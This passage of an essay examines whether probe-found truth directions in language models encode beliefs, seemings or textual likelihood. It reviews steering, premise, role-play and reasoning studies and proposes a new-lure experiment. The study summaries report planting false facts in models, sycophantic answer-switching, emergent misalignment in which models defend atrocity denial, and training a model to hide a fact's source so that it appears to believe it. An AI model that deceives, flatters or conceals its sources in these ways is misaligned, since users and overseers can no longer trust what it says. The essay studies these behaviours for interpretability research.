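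The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability for a typical model was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The probabilities were also close to coherent. Making a set of them fully consistent typically took an adjustment of 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. But they trained the probe for conditional sentences on labels that follow a consistent truth table, so some of this coherence may come from the labels.

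The measure has another quirk. In the logic that the researchers use, "Given $x$, $P$" counts as neither true nor false when $x$ is false. Suppose the model gives $P$ a probability of 0.8 of being true, and gives an unrelated statement $x$ a probability of 0.3 of being false. A coherent value for the conditional is then

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.56$$

With a threshold of 0.6, $x$ counts against the stability of $P$, although it is irrelevant to whether $P$ is true. Dies and colleagues chose this deliberately, and also report a version that removes the effect. Comparisons between beliefs of equal probability in one model are safer, because those beliefs are tested against nearly the same list of statements.

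The behavioural test compared sets of beliefs that were equally probable but differed in stability. When a user repeatedly challenged the model, the less stable set moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 per cent). The readings therefore predict something about how a model will behave in conversation, beyond how strongly it supports each statement. The researchers didn't alter any readings, so the test can't show that the model uses them.

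### What steering has shown about use

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to show that a truth direction affects what a model writes. The researchers joined each question in TruthfulQA to correct and incorrect answers and trained a probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best one identified correct answers with 83.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers found a gap of 40 per cent between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's written answers, and took it to mean that the model in some sense knew more than its answers showed.

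They then tried to close the gap by steering. Each time the model produced a token, they added to the output of each of the best heads the shift

$$\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\theta_h$ is head $h$'s truth direction, $\sigma_h$ is how much activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ is a strength that the researcher chooses. A head whose activations vary a lot along its direction therefore gets a larger push. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the truthfulness score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Pushing harder made answers more truthful but less helpful, since a model can avoid all falsehoods by answering "I have no comment". On three other datasets the improvement was smaller.

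These gains look less impressive now that Namjoo and colleagues have shown how much the wording of TruthfulQA's answers reveals about which are true. A direction learned from those answers could encode the style of someone correcting a myth. An informal experiment, *The Kinematics of Factual Commitment in Llama 3.1 8B*, is consistent with this. Adding a TruthfulQA direction to the model's activations made answers begin with words like "While many people think that", but corrected no wrong answers. This is one blog post about one model, and Li and colleagues intervened differently. They also compared the automatic scores for LLaMA-7B with human judgements and found that the scores only slightly overestimated truthfulness. So phrasing may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

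*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides better evidence of use, because it studies how models sometimes retract answers they have just given, rather than how they choose them. The researchers trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. While the model was writing its answers, these probes couldn't distinguish right ones from wrong ones, even though the model's replies to separate verification questions could contradict what it had just written. The probes' readings predicted retraction much better than correctness. Models tended to retract answers with low readings and stand by those with high ones, and steering the readings upwards made retractions rarer.

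So the same readings did well on use but badly on accuracy, even though the model apparently had the relevant knowledge. We would expect this if the wrong answer seemed right to the model at that moment, or if the model briefly believed it. The result is hard to explain if the direction tracks what people commonly accept, since few people accept most of the wrong answers. The direction might still track how likely a text is, because a model presumably rates an answer it has just written as likely.

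Other signals that researchers can decode seem to have little influence. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) examined internal assessments in three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters and described these early signals as "not useful for control", though they could help a system stop early when it is likely to fail. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction also did not improve answers. Some studies leave the matter open. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, for example, acknowledges that it did not examine whether models use their truth directions to make predictions.

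A model may use a representation even if steering fails, because the representation may be curved. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 samples from a bell-shaped distribution and had it infer the mean and spread. Its activations for these two quantities lay along curved surfaces. Adding a fixed direction can move an activation off such a surface and make it unlike any that the model normally has. The model's output may then reveal little about what it normally uses.

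### What different theories of belief ask for

On representational theories, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in reasoning and action, so a truth direction is a natural place to look for evidence of one. Dispositional theories start from what a believer tends to do. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will tend to walk round it, warn other people and be surprised if it holds their weight. On this view, a direction can at most help to cause or predict such tendencies. Interpretationists treat a system as rational and attribute beliefs to it when doing so predicts its actions well enough, so they can ignore its activations.

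A direction could therefore meet one theory's conditions for belief and be irrelevant to another's. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separately consider internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models do well on the main theories of representation, but find the evidence about their dispositions inconclusive.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common way of looking for beliefs inside a network. A researcher lists the functions that common sense assigns to belief, looks for an internal state that performs them, and, if one exists, concludes that the model has beliefs. Those functions include guiding action, so it is hard to see how a researcher could check for all of them by looking only at activations. Behaviour enters Herrmann and Levinstein's account through their use condition, which is the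 one for which they say we lack comprehensive tests.

Some philosophers would accept weaker conditions for belief. Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results fit minimal functionalism, which they count among the standard accounts of belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we may attribute beliefs to language models in the sense given by undemanding theories, without claiming that they have beliefs in every sense. This position does not extend to states that require a richly integrated mind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that these systems have unified beliefs, but it allows words like "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. The four conditions are an attempt to specify such a role, so the two positions are closer than this denial suggests.

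### Tests that use only behaviour

A model may report a probability of 30 per cent and then act as if it were 60. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for such mismatches, which they present as a way to measure the use condition. They asked models for the probability that a patient had an illness and then, in a separate conversation, asked for a decision about the same patient.

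If the stated probability is what the model believes, it should reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose that, among patients to whom the model assigns 30 per cent, those it decides to treat are ill more often than the others. Its decisions then use information that the stated probability leaves out. A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would pass this test, so a second test requires the model's choices to shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. Neither test assumes anything about the model's preferences.

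In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities lacked, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Researchers could run the same tests using a probe's readings instead of the stated probabilities. They would have to be careful because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a probe trained on labels adds information from outside the model.

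Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied the interpretationist idea more broadly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tested whether one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all of them. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, their formula is

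$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = a_j + b_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The constants $a_j$ and $b_j$ are fixed for each question, so only $z$ can reflect the model's judgment of a particular patient or player. Some of the questions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best outcome on average. In one, the model should recommend a test if the chance of disease is above a third. In another, missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test. In a third, a bet pays two dollars if the patient is ill and loses one if not. In the last two, testing or betting is worthwhile when $2z > 1 - z$, which gives the same threshold of a third.

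For the most capable models, a value of $z$ inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. When the researchers used one type of answer to predict another, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions also carried over to question types and domains that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. An interpretationist could reasonably conclude that the capable models have beliefs about these cases, even if nobody finds a truth direction in them.

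The hidden number comes from the outputs alone, though, and a probe's reading for "this patient has kidney disease" might be unrelated to it. Finding the number therefore doesn't by itself show what a truth direction encodes.

### A seeming could pass too

A direction could meet all four conditions and still encode how things seem to the model. Before the woman in the Müller-Lyer example measures the lines, how long they look determines what she says about them and how she would cut the wood. In cases like hers, where the person has no evidence yet against the appearance, an instrument that detected seemings would satisfy all four conditions. It would be accurate on simple statements, because most simple statements that seem true to an informed person are true. On clear questions, it would give opposite readings for a statement and its negation. It could be uniform if perceptual, memory and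 intellectual seemings are one type of state. And people use their seemings constantly, since they usually believe what seems true to them. This is not a flaw in the conditions for Herrmann and Levinstein's purpose, which was to identify states that it is useful to treat as beliefs.

One could reply that use involves more than a seeming provides. A seeming inclines someone to agree with a proposition, while a belief also supplies premises for further reasoning, enters into plans and affects how much the person would bet. If steering a model along a truth direction changed all of these, an inclination to agree would not explain most of the direction's effects.

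However, seemings also have broad effects, through the beliefs they produce. If someone puts a distorting lens between the woman and the drawing, he directly changes only how the lines look, but she will judge their lengths differently, buy a different amount of wood and cut it in a different place. Broad effects show that a direction encodes either what the model acts on or something that influences it. That would rule out a correlate that affects only word choice, but not a seeming.

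The reply is more convincing for beliefs that the believer isn't thinking about. Someone who takes an umbrella on a wet day relies on her belief that umbrellas keep people dry, but she need not be thinking about that proposition. If she isn't, it doesn't seem true to her on Bealer's account, because a seeming is a conscious episode. So if a direction influenced plans through propositions that the prompt never mentions, it would look more like belief than like a seeming of Bealer's kind. Sosa's dispositions to believe could still influence plans in this way.

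Most experiments on truth directions can't test this because the readings are taken at the end of a statement in the prompt. The umbrella prompt doesn't state that umbrellas keep people dry, so there is no such reading to lower. A researcher could insert the sentence, but then the model would be processing the proposition that was supposed to stay in the background. Truth probes usually measure a model's response to a sentence as it processes that sentence, which resembles a seeming or a passing judgement more than a person's stock of beliefs.

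No study has yet both intervened on a truth direction and measured its effects across a wide range of outputs. Steering studies intervene, but each looks at only a few kinds of output: a TRUE or FALSE label in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the completion of a following sentence in Ravfogel and colleagues', and the retraction of an answer in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*. Smolin and Wilder looked at 16 outputs but did not intervene on activations. A combined experiment would raise the reading for "this patient has kidney disease" and check whether the model's stated probability, recommendation and bets all shift as expected from a single higher value of $z$. If only the stated probability shifted, the direction would encode at most a tendency to say that the patient has the disease. If all three shifted together, the direction would be closely connected to whatever the model acts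 on, but a seeming that nothing in the prompt opposed could have produced the same result.

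## Does the reading stay put when the model's judgement goes the other way?

A language model that has good reasons to reject a statement it had accepted is like a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines. If the reading stays high after the model rejects the statement, the direction probably doesn't encode the model's belief.

But a steady reading proves little if only the model's words have changed, so the test needs a case where its considered judgement has changed too. A teacher who plays a medieval astronomer for her class will say that the sun goes round the earth. An instrument that detected her beliefs would give the same reading as before, because she still believes that the earth goes round the sun. Similarly, a model that changes what it says while its reading stays the same may be pretending, and may still believe what the probe shows.

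### Telling a changed judgement from a changed answer

Two results from earlier sections don't settle this question, because we don't know that the model's judgement changed in either case. CCS stayed accurate when a misleading prefix made UnifiedQA's answers less accurate, and models in the sycophancy data switched to a user's answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models that gave up correct answers under pressure, although their written reasoning still supported the correct option. When the reasoning ended, the correct letter was still the most likely next token in 84 per cent of these cases, so there is little sign that the models' judgements changed along with their answers.

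One way to detect pretence is to ask again without the instruction that prompted it. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), models that had given wrong answers when told to rated those answers again in a new conversation containing only the question and the answer. This method doesn't work for a judgement that depends on a proof, because the new conversation would omit the proof along with the instruction. The researcher should then keep the proof, leave out any instruction to play a part, and check whether the model relies on the conclusion in a task that doesn't mention that conclusion.

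### What premises do to a reading

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, varied the evidence in the prompt and measured how the readings changed. One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions. For example, a prompt might ask whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. It then gives two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there, and labels each as correct. One version of the prompt ends by labelling the answer "June" correct and the other ends by labelling it incorrect. The researchers combined the probabilities for the two versions into one reading for the answer.

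In other versions of the prompt, they described the premises as incorrect, replaced them with unrelated ones, scrambled them into random letters, or left them out. The first version is the most informative. Suppose a prompt describes as incorrect the premise that fog is made of water droplets. If the model accepts this, the premise no longer supports the answer that droplets in fog scatter light, but if it relies on its own view of fog, the answer is as well supported as before.

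Schouten and colleagues have an error score for each policy. Let $p_0$ be the reading for an answer without premises, $p_+$ the reading when the prompt calls the premises correct, and $p_-$ the reading when it calls them incorrect:

$$E_3 = \max\left(\frac{p_- - p_0}{p_+ - p_0},\, 0\right), \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p_- - p_+}{p_+ - p_0}\right|$$

If the model follows the prompt, denied premises should give the answer no support, which makes $E_3$ zero. If the model relies on its own judgement, denying the premises should make no difference, which makes $E_4$ zero. The two scores can't both be zero if the premises have any effect. With readings of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, $E_3$ is 0.25 and $E_4$ is 0.75, so the model mostly follows the prompt.

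The table gives average results for mass-mean probes in LLaMA-2 models, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The second dataset, SNLI, pairs descriptions of pictures, such as "Four children are playing in some water", with claims that follow from them or contradict them, such as "The children are wet". The error scores are averages over individual examples, so they can't be calculated from the average readings.

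| Dataset and model | Supported claim, premises "correct" | Supported claim, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted claim, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted claim, premises "correct" | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, 7B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| EntailmentBank, 13B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| SNLI, 7B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
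| SNLI, 13B | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

On the science questions, calling the premises incorrect nearly erased the difference between the readings for right and wrong answers. In the 7B model, the average reading fell from 0.86 to 0.52 for right answers and rose from 0.16 to 0.49 for wrong ones. A pupil who knows what fog is made of won't doubt her answer because a worksheet denies it. The readings therefore seem to track what follows from the text more than what the model has learned about the world. This fits a seeming that depends on context, or a correlate such as agreement with the preceding text, better than it fits a settled belief. A defender of the belief view could reply that a small model knows these facts only weakly and sensibly treats the text as evidence.

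The model has never seen the pictures that the SNLI premises describe, so it has no view of its own on whether the premises are true. Yet the scores on SNLI lean the other way, as if it relied on one. A simpler explanation is that "playing in some water" raises the reading for "wet" even when the prompt calls the description incorrect. The reading would then reflect an association between words, which is a correlate of truth. However, a wrong description is often wrong only in some detail, so even a careful reader might still think the children are probably wet.

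The effect of irrelevant premises is also evidence that the probes read a correlate of truth, because random letters shouldn't change a considered judgement about something like daylight in New York. For the probes in the table, scrambled letters moved the readings 0.40 to 0.70 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises 0.60 to 0.74 times as much. Some probes trained without premises did worse. In the 13B model, scrambled letters moved a logistic regression probe's readings on the science questions 1.8 times as much as real premises did. The scrambled lines still contained the word "correct", which may explain part of the effect.

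On the science questions, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where probes were accurate but unaffected by premises. One might expect such a layer if an appearance formed in the early layers and a judgement that takes account of the premises formed later. They also found that, in the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct. Instruction training may therefore make a model more likely to represent as true what it has just been told, even against its own evaluation.

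To test whether the direction plays a part in inference, the researchers also moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along it, in layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. Readings then fell for answers that the premises supported and rose for answers that they contradicted, by about ten percentage points at most. This is evidence against the direction encoding a correlate of truth that the model doesn't use. The result fits belief, since doubting a premise should lower confidence in what follows from it, but it also fits a seeming, since a conclusion may look less plausible when its premise does.

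These experiments show that readings change in response to evidence, but people's seemings often do too. None of the premises contradicted an appearance as persistent as the Müller-Lyer illusion, so the experiments can't show whether a reading would stay the same if the model's judgement changed.

### Facts planted by prompts and by training

*Believe It or Not* compares several ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept a false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method is to assert the fact in a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The researchers had another model write 20 prompts, as convincing as possible, and used the best one. A second method is to fine-tune Llama on 40,000 invented documents for each fact.

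Fine-tuning and prompting both reversed the truth readings for most facts, so that the probe labelled the planted claim true and the real fact false. But fine-tuned models usually kept to the planted claim through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, while prompted models often abandoned it. The researchers conclude that prompting hadn't changed what the model believed.

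If they are right, the reading changed while the belief stayed the same. The direction would then not encode belief, though it might encode how true the claim seems after a persuasive prompt. But the model may instead have believed the claim after the prompt and stopped believing it during the debate. The researchers took the readings on separate multiple-choice questions, so we can't tell whether the readings fell when the model gave up the claim.

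Another internal measure suggests that a prompted model can still reject a planted fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers translated activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into words and counted how often words like "false" and "mistaken" appeared. With a false fact in its prompt, the original model had a count well above its level with no fact. After the researchers trained the model to treat facts in the prompt as its own knowledge, the count was near zero. So truth readings may follow the prompt while another signal indicates disagreement, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

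They also warn that a changed assertion can look like a changed judgement. In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. This raised its score on their main behavioural measure of belief, but a model that has learned not to mention its source may look as if it believes the fact when it doesn't.

A probe can also find traces of what a model knew before fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell true statements from false ones across both planted and ordinary facts. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. This need not mean that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they identified. When the researchers broke one probe down into simpler features, some responded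 to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text was.

Further reasoning rarely led fine-tuned models back to the truth. The researchers tested six false facts planted in Qwen3-32B, asking for up to 30 steps of critical thinking, and no method of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the planted beliefs. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is the usual advice but still chose 450°F. This persistence is consistent with belief, but the test requires a change of judgement, which these models didn't undergo.

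A model trained on a false law of gravity came closer. It used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This looks like the fragmented belief of the man who presses the button for his old floor. Reading the truth direction during both tasks would show whether the reading changes with the belief in use or stays the same.

### Playing a character

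Sturgeon and colleagues compared what models said with their readings more directly, using false claims that their historical characters would have endorsed. In one test, they presented such a claim as the model's own previous reply, then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

They compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. The lightest was fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. Character training was more extensive and used a written account of the character's outlook and passages in which the character reflects on itself. The third was training on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Readings are again on a scale where the average falsehood is 0 and the average truth is 1.

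| Training | Rise in the reading | Model stood by the claim | Model reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three rises don't measure quite the same thing. The 0.124 rise was measured at layer 30, relative to matched falsehoods the character would have rejected. The 0.28 rise was measured at layer 56 on different claims, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

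Role-play best explains the first row. Those models stood by 65 per cent of the truths their characters would have accepted but only 14 per cent of the endorsed falsehoods, and they often withdrew a claim while still in character. Their judgement apparently hadn't changed, so a direction that encodes belief should have given the same reading throughout.

Character training is harder to interpret. The models usually defended the claims and reasoned from them, yet the reading rose by only about an eighth of the distance from false to true. Perhaps their judgement changed while the claims still seemed false to them, as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. But the models may have gone on believing that the claims were false and only played the character. A thorough actor would also defend his character's opinions and draw conclusions from them, and the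 prompt that assigned the character was still in place during these tests.

A third possibility is that the probe no longer fitted the model. Character training rotated the truth direction at layer 56, where the old and new directions had an average cosine of 0.40. At that layer, the gap between endorsed and rejected falsehoods was 0.04 with the original probe and 0.201 with a retrained one. It was 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale based on the trained model's own true and false statements. These readings depend too much on calibration to show that anything stayed the same.

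The truth probes were trained on plain text but applied to statements in a chat format, which creates a separate problem at layer 30. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested the original probe on ordinary true and false statements in the chat format, it had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. We can't yet choose between the three explanations, and the probe's poor fit to the chat format at layer 30 is reason enough not to count character training as a case of persisting appearance.

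In models with emergent misalignment, the readings and the behaviour both moved towards "true", and the rise in the readings was even larger with the original probe. This looks like a changed belief. But these models also defended simple factual errors, like "Paris is the capital of Germany", and the readings for those barely rose (by 0.01 in Llama). So the fact that a model defends a claim is poor evidence that it has come to accept it.

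In *Believe It or Not*, a prompt that vouched for a claim reversed its reading. But when Sturgeon and colleagues prompted the model to play a character who would believe a claim, its reading barely moved toward those of true statements. The statement's place in the conversation doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the method from *Believe It or Not*. As in Schouten and colleagues' experiments, the readings seem to depend much more on what the prompt presents as true than on what a character would say.

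### Readings taken while a model reasons

The most direct evidence would be probe readings taken before and after a model reasons from a tempting wrong answer to the right one. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) comes closest, tracking a probe's readings during DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on multiple-choice questions. On a question about a historical term, the probe's confidence in one answer was over 90 per cent before the reasoning began, and stayed there while the model went through all four options three times. On a question about the Python programming language, the probe's confidence in the answer it already rated most likely rose to 90 per cent as the model considered the options.

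But this probe tracks which option the model will choose, so if the model changed its choice, a successful probe's reading would have to change too. The probe has no separate reading for how true each option seems, so it could not show that the rejected option still appeared right.

Some probes give readings that differ from a model's stated confidence. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The models rated their incorrect reasoning 4.55 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the 4.87 they gave their correct reasoning. When the researchers copied activations from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning, the output became incoherent instead of correct. They take the probe to reveal an error signal that doesn't control the answer.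 This weakens the case for concluding that wrong answers seemed doubtful to the models even as they endorsed them.

Such a probe might also just be detecting hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to what the question's difficulty predicted, but they could still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. This is better evidence that activations contain information about the particular answer, though it doesn't show whether that information is an appearance, a judgement or something else.

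*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removes evidence from a forecasting prompt, or inserts something misleading, and compares the change in the model's stated probability with the change in an internal probe's output. A test of seemings could use the same comparison, but it would need evidence that refutes an appearance and a check that the model has accepted the refutation.

### Why famous puzzles are unsuitable

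A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The puzzle seems ideal because the wrong answer remains tempting even to people who can prove it's wrong.

The puzzle probably appears many times in a language model's training data, along with the tempting answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. The model can therefore give the right answer from memory without changing its judgement. "Five cents" is also the more familiar answer to the puzzle, so a high reading for it could reflect a seeming, a belief or the likelihood of the text. Changing the numbers may not help if the model recognises the type of puzzle. The naive comprehension axiom has the same problem, since textbooks that discuss it also explain Russell's paradox.

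Such puzzles may also not tempt current models at all. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), models imitated people taking tests of this kind. On one test, 41.1 per cent of people's answers were the tempting wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave one in 2,400 responses. Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 25.5 per cent of the time, but most of these errors disappeared when the researchers turned off its reasoning. If the errors had come from an appearance that reasoning corrects, turning reasoning off should have produced more of them. The model was probably working out which mistakes a person would make, so a model can give a tempting wrong answer without being tempted by it.

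### An experiment with new lures

No study described here settles the matter, but a researcher could do so with new problems that tempt the model itself. The following example is too close to a textbook exercise for real use, but it shows the design:

"A full tank loses half of its water on Monday and a third of the rest on Tuesday, so it has lost five sixths of its water."

Adding a half and a third gives five sixths, but a third of the rest is only a sixth of the tank. The true loss is

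$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Replacing "a third of the rest" with "a third of a full tank" makes five sixths correct. Two small changes in wording therefore produce four closely matched statements:

| | "so it has lost five sixths" | "so it has lost two thirds" |
|---|---|---|
| "a third of the rest" | Tempting falsehood | Surprising truth |
| "a third of a full tank" | Plain truth | Plain falsehood |

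Close matching matters because, as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) argues, a probe can succeed by picking up differences in format between datasets. The researcher would write several hundred problems of many kinds and keep those where the model gives the tempting wrong answer when it has to answer at once, but not after working through the problem. She should choose the problems from one set of runs and take the readings from another, so that lucky runs don't affect the result.

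She would take each reading at the statement's full stop, in three conditions. In the first, the statement follows an irrelevant passage as long as the proof used in the second. An empty prompt would be a poor comparison, since random letters moved Schouten and colleagues' readings. In the second, the statement follows a supplied proof with two steps, that half the tank is left after Monday and that a third of that half is a sixth of the tank. The proof should stop before the total and never call the statement false, because the probe might respond to those words alone. In the third, the model writes its own derivation and the prompt then repeats the statement. In the first two conditions, the statement should also appear before the passage or proof, so that it appears twice in all three.

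The supplied proof keeps the text constant, but the model may go along with it without accepting it. The derivation is better evidence of the model's judgement, but its wording varies and may state the verdict. To reduce this problem, the researcher could compare correct and incorrect derivations of the same problem, cutting both off before their conclusions. The wording around the statement must stay the same in every condition, since Poulis and colleagues found that asking for a judgement changes the truth direction, although replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference to their results. She should also take readings at several layers, because *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that signals of correctness can depend on the layer and the position in the reasoning.

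To check the model's judgement, the researcher would continue each run separately and ask for a decision, such as how many litres to order to refill a 600-litre tank. The lure leads to 500 and the correct reasoning to 400. The researcher would count a change of judgement only when the model orders 500 before the proof and 400 afterwards. The prompt should not include any instruction to role-play.

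The main measure is how far the tempting falsehood stands above the plain one. If $r$ is the average reading, let

$$G = r(\text{tempting falsehood}) - r(\text{plain falsehood})$$

Suppose the two readings are 0.8 and 0.2 before the proof, so $G$ is 0.6. If they are 0.7 and 0.1 afterwards, both have fallen but $G$ is still 0.6, so the statement has kept its whole advantage. If they are 0.15 and 0.1, $G$ is 0.05 and the advantage is almost gone. The researcher must also place ordinary truths and falsehoods, such as statements about Toronto, after the same passages. If the probe can't separate these, it no longer works after these passages and its other readings there mean little.

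Two more conditions would help rule out the possibility that the reading tracks how likely the text is or what the model is pretending to believe. In one, a line before the statement identifies it as the next claim on a worksheet, without endorsing it. This makes the statement more likely as text but gives the model no reason to believe it. In the other, the model first accepts the proof and then plays a pupil who has made the mistake.

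| What the researcher does | If the direction encodes a seeming | If it encodes a belief | If it encodes likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the model to reject the tempting falsehood, by a proof or its own derivation | $G$ can stay large | $G$ falls to about zero | $G$ changes only if the statements' probabilities as text change |
| Leads the model to accept the surprising truth | The reading can stay below that of the plain truth | The reading rises to that of the plain truth | The reading depends on the statement's probability as text |
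| Announces the tempting falsehood without endorsing it | No change | No change | The reading rises |
| Has the model play the mistaken pupil after the proof | The reading can stay high | The reading stays low | The reading rises |

A correlate other than likely text would need its own control. For instance, a direction that encodes a word association might give the tempting falsehood a high reading because "half", "third" and "five sixths" go together. The plain truth contains the same words, so the researcher could compare the readings for the two statements before the proof, when the model accepts both. She could also include tempting falsehoods that don't depend on familiar combinations of words.

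If $G$ stays large while the model orders 400 litres, and the controls rule out pretence, a direction that tracks likely text, and a badly fitting probe, that is strong evidence against a single belief and good evidence for a seeming. If $G$ falls to zero, the result is less informative, because the direction may encode either belief or a seeming that faded, since a proof can stop a falsehood from appearing true. Using problems that still tempt people after they have seen the solution would make a faded seeming less likely, though what tempts people may not tempt a model.

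A large $G$ could also come from a second belief that conflicts with the first, as in the model with the false law of gravity. To test for this, the researcher could give the model a longer task after the proof, such as planning a week of deliveries to the tank. If the plan sometimes assumes a loss of 500 litres, and steering the reading down prevents this, the model probably has fragmented beliefs. If the model always plans for 400 litres, and the reading affects only how readily it agrees with the sentence about five sixths, a persisting appearance is the better explanation.

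## Is truth part of the content, or a way of taking the content?

Suppose someone ran the experiment with the leaking tank, and the reading for the tempting falsehood stayed high after the model had rejected it. Something in the activations would still mark the statement as true. But a mark of truth isn't necessarily an appearance of truth. For a sentence such as "Toronto is in Canada", a truth direction might carry any of these:

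- the content of the sentence, that Toronto is in Canada;
- a content about the sentence, that "Toronto is in Canada" is true;
- an attitude, that of taking it that Toronto is in Canada.

A person can have either of the last two without the other. Someone who knows no Spanish may learn from a friend that the sentence "La nieve es blanca" is true. She then believes something about the sentence, but she hasn't learned from this that snow is white. A toddler can take it to be raining without having any thoughts about sentences.

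A general truth direction can't carry the content of each sentence. True statements about Toronto and about a Spanish word both score high on it, so the score doesn't show what a statement is about. The rest of the activation has to carry that information. The direction might still carry a label ("this sentence is true") or an attitude toward the content.

### Why adding "true" is not judging

In *The Thought* (1918), Gottlob Frege distinguished between grasping a thought, judging that it is true, and asserting it, which makes the judgement public. By a "thought" he meant a content that can be true or false. A juror can grasp the thought that the defendant was at home before she decides whether it is true. When she says, "If the defendant was at home, the witness is lying," she asserts the whole conditional but not that the defendant was at home.

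It is tempting to think that judging means adding the word "true" to a thought. Frege pointed out that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". The longer sentence can also occur without being a judgement, for instance when an actor speaks it on stage. In his logical notation, Frege therefore gave judgement a sign of its own:

$$\text{—}\,A \qquad\qquad \vdash A$$

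The horizontal line presents the content $A$ for consideration. The vertical stroke shows that the writer judges $A$ to be true, without adding anything to the content.

A truth label in a language model's activations could similarly be one more piece of content. A librarian might shelve books under "fact" by following a publisher's catalogue. Her labels could be accurate enough for a visitor to sort true books from false ones, even if she had never opened the books and nothing in them seemed true to her.

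The truth direction has a rather similar role in the toy model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, since it affects how much the model relies on what it has memorised. But they also report that the direction can emerge when every training sequence is true. In that case it can't have developed to sort out unreliable texts, because there are none.

The comparison with a librarian is imperfect because she has her own beliefs apart from the labels, while in a language model only later computation can use the label. If a library sent every book marked "fact" to engineers who relied on those books to build bridges, we might say that the whole organisation took the books to be true. So a label can be part of an attitude if the rest of the system treats labelled contents as true, which we can't infer from the label's accuracy.

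### What a log of attitudes would need

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", which means recording an AI system's propositional attitudes over time, such as its beliefs, goals and suppositions. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

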